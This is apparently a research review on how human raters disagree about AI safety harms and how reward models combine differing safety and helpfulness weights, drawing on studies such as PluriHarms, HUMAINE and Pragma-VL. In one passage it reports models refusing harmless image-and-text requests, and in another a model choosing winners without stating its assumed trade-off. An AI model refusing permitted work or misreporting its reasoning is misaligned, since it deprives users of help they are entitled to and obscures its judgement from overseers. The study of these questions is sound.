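In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States each rate the same 150 requests. The researchers started with 5,692 requests from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write a version of each at 11 levels, from benign to clearly harmful. A search algorithm then picked 150 versions that covered many kinds of harm but favoured borderline cases. Nearly two thirds came from the middle three levels.

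Participants saw the requests in random order. For each one, they imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer, then rated the harm from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded eight other people who failed attention checks. The remaining raters gave clearly harmful test requests an average score of 92 and clearly benign ones an average of 7, so they evidently understood the scale. As with Google's ratings, nobody had to trade safety against helpfulness.

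The researchers fitted separate regressions to find what predicted the ratings. The rater traits they tested were ten demographic characteristics and three scores summarising questionnaires on values, empathy and knowledge of AI.

| Predictors | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Features of the request | 0.273 |
| Rater traits | 0.0232 |
| Rater traits and interactions between traits | 0.0686 |

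The shares come from different models, so they don't add up to a total. They also depend on the mix of requests. A dataset with more obviously benign and obviously harmful requests would have more variance between items and a smaller share for raters, even if the same people took part.

Raters may still disagree even though traits explain only 2% of the variation. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation is between requests, which limits how much any trait can explain. Traits also capture only the differences that follow age, politics or the other characteristics the researchers measured. In Google's ratings, most of the variation in strictness was within demographic groups. And a trait that raises or lowers all of a person's ratings can't represent someone who is strict about medicine and relaxed about fiction. The researchers did test whether traits changed the effect of particular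 harms, but the largest such change was about one point on the 100-point scale for a typical difference in both the trait and the harm.

Predicting each person's ratings from that person's other ratings is a better test, because it doesn't depend on choosing the right traits. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict each person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 25.4 points when the examples were the group's average ratings, and by 19.6 when they were the person's own. Random slips on one request don't help predict the next, so the improvement is evidence of lasting differences between people, at least over the hour or so that the task took.

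Some of those differences seem specific to a subject. When the model was given only 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, it did better with ratings of similar requests than with a random selection. If raters differed only in general strictness, a random selection should have worked about as well. When the examples were group averages, choosing similar requests made no consistent difference.

### Inconsistent raters or different requests?

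Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these ratings in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and argue, more pessimistically, that many recorded judgements don't express a stable preference. PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, so they looked for pairs with similar wording and found seven. In 240 of the 673 cases where the same person rated both requests in a pair (36%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

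This overstates the noise because four of the seven pairs differ in substance. In one pair, the first request asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps. Raters gave them average ratings of 28 and 51, a sensible distinction. Across the four pairs, 106 of the large differences were in the direction the researchers expected.

The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are more informative. In 71% of 281 cases, the two ratings differed by 15 points or less, and in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. But the average ratings for those requests were 80 and 65, so raters as a group saw a difference between them. Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore comes from differences between the items.

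The second measure, the inconsistency ratio, covers all raters. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme with at least five requests, they divided the variance of the ratings by the variance expected from the same number of randomly chosen ratings by that rater. Raters with ratios below the median rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the rest, and the ratio correlated at −0.65 with raters' average ratings. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements.

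However, the ratio is based on ratings of different requests, and the requests within a theme were meant to vary in harmfulness. Suppose two raters each have an overall variance of 1,000 and rate five requests about privacy. One gives 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, for a ratio of 0.02. The other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, for a ratio of 1, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The second rater may be distinguishing mild requests from serious ones, and both raters might give the same ratings a week later. Strict raters who score everything in a theme near 100 will have low ratios and high averages, which could produce much of the correlation.

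The paper's headline result is that removing raters with high ratios reverses the majority judgement on 18.6% of requests. Its appendix reports a simulation with panels of five raters, in which drawing only from raters with low ratios changed 17 of the 150 majorities, or 11%, and drawing only from raters with high ratios changed another 11. Together these make 28 of 150, or 18.7%, which is close to the headline figure, so removing raters with high ratios probably reverses only about 11% of majorities.

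In a model of 97 raters, none of the demographic or psychological traits had a clear effect on the ratio. The largest coefficient was 0.044, for women, compared with a baseline of 0.866. Developers therefore can't screen out inconsistent raters by their background. In the same model, the variance between themes was more than four times the variance between raters (0.036 against 0.008), as one would expect if the ratio mainly reflects how varied the requests in a theme are.

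### A rough division of the PluriHarms variance

Together, the two studies are enough for a rough estimate of all four parts. Li and colleagues report that random guesses missed the ratings by 38.6 points on average. If the guesses were spread evenly over the scale, individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 35.

- **Items:** at least 39% of the variance. A model using a language model's internal representation of each request explained that much.
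- **Raters:** about 16%. The 13-point gap between the two halves of the group, and its t statistic of 5.31, imply that raters' averages have a standard deviation of about 14 points.
- **Repeats:** perhaps 19%. If the three equivalent pairs are treated as repeats, and the differences above 30 points average about 45, one rating has an error of about 15 points.
- **Raters by items:** at most about 26%, which is what remains.

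The estimate for repeats is the weakest, since it comes from three pairs of requests that were not quite identical. But real differences between raters probably account for well over the 2% of total variance that traits explain. Even that 2% may be due to chance, because thirteen meaningless traits would be expected to explain about 13% of the differences between 100 people's averages, which is about 2% of the total variance here. The regression on traits had no separate term for each rater, so it treated 15,000 ratings from 100 people as independent evidence about traits.

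Differences in general strictness also explain only part of the gain from personalised prediction. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, knowing each person's average score would reduce the error from 25.4 points to about 23, which is a little under half of the improvement. The rest could come from people's reactions to particular subjects, or from how widely each person spreads their scores, which a personal slope would capture.

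### Misreading a policy consistently

A rater can answer consistently but misunderstand the question. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* looks for such cases in the third round of Google's ratings. A language model marked which concepts from a list, such as a false claim or a follow-up question from the chatbot, appeared in each conversation. The researchers then fitted simple rules of the form "unsafe if these concepts appear together" to each rater's labels, and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

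Some raters judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply, which the researchers call an operational failure. Some objected to a change of subject, which the researchers attribute to an ambiguity in the policy. Clearer instructions could fix both problems but would not remove a difference in values.

To check the method, the researchers had GPT-4o act as two artificial raters, telling one to treat content about weapons as safe and the other to treat content about drugs as safe. The fitted rules recovered the difference. But for five ordinary language-model raters, the rules matched only 71% to 83% of held-out labels on one dataset, so a rule that appears in only one person's model could be an artefact of fitting. The study gives examples of misreading but doesn't count the people who misread, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement they caused. The researchers also acknowledge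 that the rules don't explain why raters disagree, only what they disagree about.

The variance formula counts a misreading as a lasting difference, and repeating the conversations would confirm it. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. With more data, a hierarchical model would estimate the misreading more precisely and shrink it less.

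### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Training and shared instructions don't necessarily remove such differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then used eight five-point scales to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales. The intraclass correlation here estimates the share of the variance in single ratings that reflects differences between the responses. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than about responses on attention deficit disorder.

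The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. Psychiatrist A's ratings averaged 3.8 and psychiatrist C's averaged 2.1. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 to 332 of all 360 responses (92%), so about 157 of the 170 would be expected even if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. The figures show a large difference in general strictness but are weak evidence of how the two psychiatrists reacted to particular responses.

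The raters explained the difference in interviews afterward. C gave high marks only when a response stated that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A said they focused on avoiding harm, C on cultural context, and psychiatrist B on whether the user would go on to seek help. These are plausible reasons for lasting disagreement, and they make it unlikely that C was clicking 2 without reading.

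People can misreport their reasons, though, and C's stated rule is easy to test by checking whether the responses with high marks contain the disclaimer. Jafari and colleagues also argue that C's ratings of potential harm fit the same strict outlook. That argument requires a high score to mean more harm, but they describe 5 as the best score on every scale.

Each psychiatrist rated each response once, so the researchers couldn't measure how often an expert would change a rating. Three people are also too few to show how much psychiatrists in general differ. With three raters from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between raters runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The prior would therefore largely determine how far a hierarchical model pulled C towards the other two.

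### Three labels for each post

Many datasets have three raters per item but far more items. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on 950 of the test posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were split only between hate speech and offensive. The researchers suggest that people set the boundary between the two in different places.

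To test whether careless reading could explain the splits, they compared the words that crowdworkers had highlighted to justify their labels. In 73.1% of pairs with different labels, the shared words made up at least 30% of all the words that either person had highlighted. This makes it less likely that people had overlooked part of the post. But the overlap would also be high if people highlighted the same insult and then wavered between "offensive" and "hate speech". Average overlap was about the same whether two people gave the same label (0.57) or different ones (0.59).

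Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three labels per post can't separate different thresholds from noise. If two thirds of crowdworkers would always call a post hate speech and one third would always call it offensive, three people chosen at random from a large group will disagree two thirds of the time. They will disagree just as often if everyone is equally unsure and chooses "hate speech" with a probability of two thirds and "offensive" otherwise.

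Having 100 people label the post once each would measure the two-thirds share more accurately but still wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish them, because everyone would repeat their label in the first case and only 56% would in the second.

A person's labels on other posts can help if their threshold is similar across posts. The researchers trained a model with a separate output for each of 106 crowdworkers. Its accuracy on disputed posts was 54.5%, compared with 57.9% for a model trained on majority labels. The researchers averaged the 106 outputs and scored the result against the majority label, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that individual thresholds are unpredictable. A more relevant test would compare each output with new labels from the same crowdworker.

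### The data that identify each part

The table shows what an analyst needs to estimate each part, and what a model has to assume otherwise.

| Quantity | Data that identify it | Assumption without these data |
|---|---|---|
| General strictness of raters | Rater identities and items that many raters share | Different raters saw equally harmful items |
| Harmfulness of items | Several raters for each item | One person's rating represents the group |
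| Lasting reactions to items, as distinct from repeat error | The same rater judging the same item more than once | Lasting reactions are zero, or follow measured features such as severity or topic |
| Reasons for a lasting difference | Explanations, interviews or tests of how raters understood the task | All raters answered the same question |

In PluriHarms, everyone rates the same items, which is the crossed design that the first two rows require. Pandita and Welty (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, note that evaluations typically have only three to five ratings per item, often without identifiers that link a rater's judgements across items. Without identifiers, an analyst can see that an item divides raters but can't tell whether the same raters are strict each time.

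Different parts of the variance also need different remedies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the variance in a similar way for language models that judge whether AI answers are safe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their reactions to particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The paper recommends recalibrating or removing a judge whose scores are generally far from the others', and reviewing individual cases where the judges' reactions differ. Removing a human rater is harder to justify, because low scores can reflect a deliberate standard, as psychiatrist C's did.

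Repeats add fairly little work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is too few to measure one rater's consistency precisely. A rater who makes the same choice again 70% of the time in the long run could easily do so on anywhere from 50% to 90% of 20 repeated items. Individual error rates therefore need partial pooling too. The average rate is easier to estimate, and 20 repeats from each of 100 raters would measure it to within about two percentage points.

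Explanations take more work to collect than repeat ratings, but a developer doesn't need them for every judgement. It could first have raters judge the same items again, see which raters still differ from the group and on which items, and then ask those raters how they understood the task and why they chose as they did.

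## What a reward model does with unequal weights

A developer who knows each rater's safety weight still has to combine the weights into one reward, and the result depends on the rule used. Suppose a user asks how to fast for ten days without seeing a doctor. A full answer gives a day-by-day plan. A partial answer explains the main dangers and covers only a one-day fast. A refusal suggests seeing a doctor. Half the raters have a safety weight of 0.8 and half have 0.2, as in the even split of the constructed example.

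| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Value at weight 0.8 | Value at weight 0.2 | Average value | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.600 | 0.36 |
| Partial | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.525 | 0.51 |
| Refusal | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.550 | 0.28 |

At the average safety weight, 0.5, the full answer scores highest, although the cautious camp ranks it last. A rule that protects the worse-off camp compares the answers by the lower of the two camps' values. This rule selects the partial answer, even though that answer has the lowest average value.

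If a developer replaces the two camps with a single safety weight, the partial answer will never get the highest reward. The full answer scores higher than the partial answer at any weight below 0.59, and the refusal scores higher than it at any weight above 0.47.

### When the average weight is enough

Write S and H for an answer's safety and helpfulness scores and wⱼ for rater j's safety weight. The rater values the answer at wⱼS + (1 − wⱼ)H. The average over n raters is

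(1/n) × Σ(wⱼS + (1 − wⱼ)H) = w̄S + (1 − w̄)H

where w̄ is the average weight. S and H come outside the sum because they are the same for every rater. Averaging the weights therefore gives the same result as averaging the raters' values.

If the developer wants the highest average value, losing the spread of the weights does no harm. Camps at 0.8 and 0.2 lead to the same choice as camps at 0.6 and 0.4, or as a hundred raters who all have a weight of 0.5. Shrinking every estimate towards the group mean is harmless for the same reason, provided the mean is right.

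The proof assumes that values are linear and that raters agree on the scores. Suppose the cautious camp scores the full answer at 0.1 for safety and the other camp scores it at 0.3. The average score is still 0.2, so at the average weight, safety adds 0.10 to the answer's value. But the true average contribution is 0.07, because the raters who give safety the most weight also give the answer the lowest safety score.

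Raters must also express their values in the same unit. Each rater's weights on safety and helpfulness sum to one, which treats all raters as caring equally strongly about which answer is chosen. If the less cautious camp cared three times as strongly as the other camp, the right safety weight for the whole group would be 0.35.

A reward model is ordinarily trained on raters' choices, so it doesn't apply the averaging rule exactly. If each camp always picks the answer it values more, the raters split evenly on every pair of these answers. All three answers then have the same Borda count, and a Bradley-Terry model gives them the same reward. Training against that reward wouldn't change the language model's balance between the three answers.

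### Protecting the worse-off

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a formula that covers both rules and the cases between them. If uⱼ is the value that rater j gets from an answer, the rule selects the answer with the highest total of

uⱼ^ρ / ρ

When ρ is 1, this is the averaging rule. As ρ falls below 1, raising a low value counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount, and when ρ is very negative, only the worst-off rater matters.

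When ρ is 0, a logarithm replaces the formula, and the rule ranks answers by the product of the raters' values, which economists call Nash welfare. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to every rater with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Both answers average 2, but with two raters, one from each half, the products are 4 and 3, so the first answer ranks higher.

In the fasting example, Nash welfare still selects the full answer, by 0.30 to 0.28. The partial answer wins only when ρ falls below about −0.5. A developer who wants to protect the cautious camp therefore has to decide how strongly to protect it, because a mildly egalitarian rule doesn't change which answer is selected here.

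Under the rule that protects the worst-off, the choice of answer depends on how far apart the estimated weights are. With a well-chosen γ, the beta model estimated the two camps' weights at about 0.75 and 0.25, and the rule still selects the partial answer. With γ fixed at 20, the estimates were 0.6 and 0.4. At those weights the full and partial answers tie, because each has a value of 0.52 for the camp it serves worse. With any stronger shrinkage, the rule would select the full answer.

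A serious drawback of protecting the worst-off is that it ignores how many raters are in each camp. If 99 raters had a safety weight of 0.2 and one had a weight of 0.8, the rule would still select the partial answer. Each of the 99 would lose 0.33 so that one rater could gain 0.18, and that rater might have clicked carelessly. Another option is to randomise, giving the full answer half the time and the refusal half the time. The camps would then get 0.59 and 0.56 on average, more than either gets from the partial answer, but each user would receive an answer that one of the camps ranks last.

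Egalitarian rules also need data that many preference datasets lack. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that a developer with only one comparison per rater, like the drivers' single votes, can't determine which of two answers such a rule should rank higher. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each identified rater are enough to recover the distribution of rater types, and the developer can then apply any rule.

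Ding and colleagues instead apply their formula to how accurately the training labels represent each person. A language model guesses everyone's preferences, and the developer can afford to replace only some of the guesses with people's own labels. Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the budget could meet every group's minimum requirement.

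In experiments with synthetic preferences, researchers favoured a chosen group and people whom the guesses represented badly. Real labels for 20% of the comparisons then closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on guesses alone and training on real labels alone. This suggests collecting more judgements from the raters whose weights are least certain, instead of relying on the group mean to make up for missing data, but it doesn't settle how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

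### Low-rank reward models

Some reward models keep separate weights for each rater. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe low-rank reward modelling, which learns a small number of reward components from the data. Each component scores every answer, and rater j's reward is a weighted sum of the K components:

rⱼ = wⱼ₁R₁ + wⱼ₂R₂ + … + wⱼ_K·R_K

All raters share the same components, but each rater has their own non-negative weights that sum to one, so the method pools the components completely without pooling the weights. Nothing guarantees that any component corresponds to safety.

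*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* uses this method as the first stage of a pipeline meant to keep an AI system up to date as people's values change. Training adjusts the components and the weights together to make the following loss, added up over all recorded comparisons, as small as possible:

log(1 + e^−(rⱼ(chosen) − rⱼ(rejected)))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the rater's own reward in place of a shared one. Since every comparison counts equally, raters who judge more pairs have more influence on the components. If 90 raters judge 100 pairs each and ten cautious raters judge 20 each, the cautious raters are 10% of the raters but contribute only about 2% of the loss. Bose and colleagues avoid this by dividing each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons that rater made.

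Too few components can hide a minority completely. With one component and non-negative weights, every rater's reward ranks the answers in the same order. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on synthetic raters, who had opposite preferences on 37% of the pairs of answers. With one component, the method predicted 51% of held-out choices, about the same as guessing. With two, it predicted 89%. One component was as accurate as two when weights could be negative, because a rater could then reverse the shared ranking. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* also allows negative weights in its experiments.

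Negative weights don't help when no component describes what sets the minority apart. Suppose 90 raters have a safety weight of 0.3, but half of them prefer long answers and half prefer short ones. Ten other raters have a safety weight of 0.9 and don't care about length. If the model has two components, the best fit may use both to represent the disagreement about length, with a safety weight of 0.3 in each. Every mixture of the two then keeps safety and helpfulness in the majority's proportions. Partial pooling would gradually correct this error as a rater supplied more comparisons, but with these two components, one of the ten could supply a thousand and still have an effective safety weight of 0.3.

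The pipeline makes such an omission hard to correct later. When values change, it recruits new people and fits only their weights, keeping the components fixed. A theorem bounds the distance between the values of the people the pipeline represents and those of the current population. The bound adds up errors in the estimated weights, chance in who was recruited, and the age of the older records. But the theorem defines a person's values as the closest match that the existing components allow, so the bound leaves out any error from preferences that no component can express.

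Average accuracy is a poor test for this problem. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares several other kinds of personalised reward model on two datasets, separating users with common preferences from those with rare ones. The table shows the share of choices that four of the models predicted correctly.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
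|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| GPO | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| P-RLHF | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

On Personal-LLM, GPO (Group Preference Optimization) did slightly better than the shared model for the majority and far worse for the minority. A model given information about each user may therefore still fail to represent unusual users. PAFO, Zhao and colleagues' own method, trains a specialist model for each group and then trains one model to reproduce the specialists' judgements. It reduced the gap between majority and minority without harming the majority, but it requires knowing during training which users have minority preferences.

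It is unclear how much low-rank models improve predictions for real people. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with *LoRe* formatted rejected answers differently from chosen ones, so a model could identify the rejected answer from its brackets and commas. When they corrected this, LoRe's accuracy on held-out choices fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than that of the reward model it was built on.

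### A jury of reward models

In the pipeline's second stage, a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personalised reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer can see how each juror voted and can change the jury or the rule without retraining. A minority's weights therefore remain visible up to the vote, but the rule determines whether they affect the result.

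*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* tests this with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral weights the author set by hand. With 20 comparisons per person, the fitted rewards ordered 86% to 91% of pairs the same way as the true rewards. On a question about gender equality, a jury drawn equally from all three centuries most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite under plurality voting and instant runoff. Under the Borda count and Copeland's rule, which counts wins in head-to-head contests, it most often chose the 20th-century jury's favourite.

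The paper suggests that the voting rule matters more when jurors come from different periods. The four rules agreed on only one of three questions for the mixed jury, but in seven of nine cases for juries from a single century. However, all four rules agreed on all three questions for the 20th-century jury, even though it was almost as divided as the mixed one, with an average correlation between jurors' rankings of only 0.08 or 0.09. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, and three questions are too few to identify the cause.

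None of these voting rules would protect the worse-off camp in the fasting example. With 16 cautious jurors and 14 others, all four select the refusal. If two cautious jurors changed camps, all four would select the full answer. The partial answer is nobody's first choice, so instant runoff eliminates it immediately.

To select the partial answer, a rule must use the size of the jurors' rewards as well as their rankings. But the pipeline assumes all raters are equally consistent, so such a rule could treat careful raters as if they cared more.

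### Weights that change with the request

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, vary the weights by request instead of by rater. They argue that a fixed balance makes models that interpret images and text refuse harmless requests, and also comply with dangerous ones when the danger is visible only in the image. If everyone wants more caution about a picture of a weapon than about a recipe, weights that vary by request can satisfy all of them. In terms of the model for raters and tasks, this method has a task term but no rater term, so it would give Ana and Ben the same weights as each other on any given request.

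A language model chooses the weights. For each answer, GPT-4o gives a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from −2 to 2, and picks one of five pairs of weights to suit the request. It does this five times. The most frequent scores become the labels, but Wen and colleagues found that taking the most frequent weights led the reward model to rely too heavily on one fixed pair. They therefore adjust the weights with a random step:

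final weight = base weight + d × (target weight − base weight)

The target gives more weight to the objective whose scores vary less. The random number d lies between 0 and 1 and tends to be larger when the two objectives differ more in how much their scores vary.

Suppose GPT-4o repeatedly gives an answer the same helpfulness score but alternates between −2 and 2 for harmlessness. The adjustment then moves weight from safety to helpfulness. If the base weight on safety is 0.75, the target is 0.25 and d is 0.5, the final weight on safety is 0.5. In the fasting example, that would change the best answer from the refusal to the full plan. If the helpfulness scores varied instead, the adjustment would raise the weight on safety.

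Wen and colleagues reason that varying scores indicate uncertainty, and that the weights should favour the objective on which the ratings agree. But safety and helpfulness are separate aims, and uncertainty about whether an answer is dangerous doesn't make danger less important. Their weighting would make sense if the two were measurements of the same quantity, because a precise measurement deserves more weight than a noisy one. The cautious score that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested instead penalises answers whose scores vary.

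The variation here comes from five runs of one model, so it is closer to repeat error than to disagreement between people. Applying the same rule to human raters would be riskier, because it would reduce the safety weight of a request when half the raters saw serious danger in it and half saw none.

The trained reward model reproduced 96% of the weighted preferences in held-out data when the two answers' scores were at least two points apart, compared with 79% for a model with a single output. The trained model therefore learned GPT-4o's labels well, but people might choose different weights. A survey of raters on a sample of the requests could test this.

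Language models can also set weights without being told to. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1-sol pairs of answers in which each answer won on different criteria, without saying how to weigh the criteria. It named a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off it had assumed.

### Sets of weights on the HUMAINE data

Pan and colleagues propose keeping a set of admissible weights and naming a winner only if every weighting in the set gives the same winner. They tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset that Petrova, Gordon and Blindow collected from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). Each participant talked to two AI models at once about a subject of their choice, then chose the better one or declared a tie in four categories: task performance; communication;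 fluidity; and trust, ethics and safety. Finally, they picked an overall winner.

HUMAINE's analysis pools partially across demographic groups. Petrova and colleagues give each AI model an overall skill on each criterion, then add adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. They estimate how large these adjustments tend to be, with a prior that favours small ones. At the prior's average size, a typical adjustment would move an AI model's chance of winning an evenly matched contest from 50% to only about 52%, ignoring ties. The data still showed clear differences between groups. An AI model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity.

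The analysis has no term for individual participants, so it treats two people of the same age, ethnicity and politics as interchangeable. It also has no interactions like those that mattered for gender and ethnicity in Google's safety ratings. More importantly for objective weights, the adjustments describe which AI models each group prefers on each criterion, but not how much safety counted in the group's choice of overall winner.

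Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that either the AI models are similarly safe or ordinary conversations seldom test the difference. Either way, most of these comparisons contain little information about how much weight participants give to safety.

Pan and colleagues checked their rules against 30,425 comparisons from a later release. They counted an error when a rule gave one AI model as the winner but the same participant had chosen the other.

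| Rule for naming a winner | Comparisons decided | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all four criteria | 87.8% | 1.94% |
| Same winner for all weights between 0.20 and 0.40 | 80.5% | 0.97% |
| Same winner throughout the safety-protective set | 79.7% | 0.92% |
| Better on at least one criterion and worse on none | 78.0% | 0.87% |

The last rule uses no weights. Letting each weight take any value between 0.20 and 0.40 decided another 756 comparisons. In each of these, three criteria favoured one AI model and the fourth favoured the other. Their error rate was 3.9%, so the low overall rate understates the risk of error in this group.

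The safety-protective set allows a weight of up to 0.55 on the trust, ethics and safety criterion and up to 0.40 on each of the other three, with a minimum of 0.10 for every weight. Safety can then outweigh the other three criteria combined, so the rule gives no verdict in any of the 238 cases where safety conflicted with all three. It still gives one in the other 518.

In the published totals, there were 225 cases in which safety stood alone against the other three criteria and the participant chose an overall winner. Participants went with safety in 14 of them (6.2%). When one of the other criteria stood alone, they went with it in 14 of 498 such cases (2.8%). This suggests that safety was somewhat more likely to override everything else, but 14 cases are weak evidence, and participants still usually sided with the other three criteria.

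These error rates are low partly because the rules used each participant's own judgements of the criteria. Pan and colleagues tested how much this matters on MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. On 2,707 comparisons, the rule that needs no weights had an error rate of 0.6% with the rater's own judgements and 28.8% with the average of the other three raters' judgements.

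Differences in weights can't explain that increase, because the rule doesn't use weights. Raters disagreed about which answer was more helpful, truthful or harmless. A reward model that gives every answer a single safety score would miss this disagreement even if it had perfect weights for each rater. The disagreement also means that the averaging proof's assumption that raters share the same scores may be stronger than its assumption of a linear form.

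In the fasting example, a set containing every safety weight from 0.2 to 0.8 would leave every comparison between two answers unresolved. This accurately reflects the disagreement, but the system still has to respond to the user. The unresolved cases can at least guide human review. On HUMAINE, some cases were resolved with equal weights but not with the set from 0.20 to 0.40. These cases made up 8.3% of the equal-weight decisions and contained 54% of the errors.

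### One safety standard or several

Much of the case for a common safety standard is that it protects people other than the user. Someone fasting mostly risks their own health, but someone who asks for a toxic gas recipe may also endanger the neighbours. The neighbours had no say in that risk, so the user's low weight on safety is a poor reason to expose them to it. Personal weights also invite misuse. If a system infers weights from a user's choices, a person who wants dangerous help can keep choosing risky answers until the inferred weight on safety is very low.

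A common standard is also easier to check, because a developer can test one policy before release, whereas a system with personal weights needs testing across the whole range that users might reach. The evidence that developers can learn useful personal weights from ordinary preference data is also weak. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal terms for new users of the Community Alignment dataset, the terms never beat the shared weights. With five comparisons per user, they lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

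The first argument for personal weights is that a common standard can give people answers they value less. In the fasting example, the two camps get values of 0.82 and 0.84 when each receives its favourite answer, but no single answer gives both camps more than 0.51. In many requests, as in this one, the user bears most of the risk and also most of the harm from a refusal. Personal weights can also protect cautious users, who would get answers they consider reckless if a less cautious majority set the average.

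The developer also has to decide how to set a common standard. If it averages the raters' weights, the standard depends on whom it recruited and how it screened them. South Asian and East Asian raters in Google's data differed clearly in how readily they called a conversation unsafe, so a different mix of raters would have produced a different standard. Experts could set the standard instead, but the three psychiatrists who trained together still disagreed about what made an answer safe. Either way, users who disagree with the standard would have no way to adjust it.

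The weak results for personal terms are also less decisive than they look, because they come mostly from ordinary conversations, in which safety and helpfulness seldom conflict.

One compromise is to set a minimum safety score for everyone and let users' weights decide among the answers that meet it. With a minimum of 0.5, no one gets the fasting plan. Cautious users get the refusal, which they value at 0.82, and the others get the partial answer, which they value at 0.51. Weights alone can't produce this policy, because no safety weight selects the partial answer when the full one is available. Pan and colleagues also note that an absolute veto needs a separate rule.

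People will also disagree about the minimum. A minimum of 0.15 would exclude nothing, and one of 0.6 would leave only the refusal, which the less cautious camp values at 0.28. A developer could reasonably set a higher minimum for risks to other people than for risks that fall mainly on an adult user. That would require scoring the two kinds of harm separately, because a single safety score combines them.

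Above the minimum, the system still has to estimate each user's weights, and partial pooling determines what new users get. If the users resemble the constructed 90–10 group, the estimate for a cautious new user starts at the group mean of 0.36 and averages only 0.49 after two judgements. If the minimum allowed all three fasting answers, the system would give this person the full plan, because it switches to the refusal only above 0.53.

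Asking users directly might be quicker. Pan and colleagues took up to four of each MultiPref rater's earlier choices between answers with conflicting strengths, and kept every set of weights consistent with them. At least one set fitted 78 of the 80 raters, and the lack of any fit for the other two would warn a developer that simple weights don't describe them. But when the researchers used the personal sets to decide previously unresolved comparisons, 16 of the 106 verdicts contradicted the rater's own choice. A 15% error rate might be acceptable for choosing between two writing styles, but it is high for deciding how much danger a person will accept.
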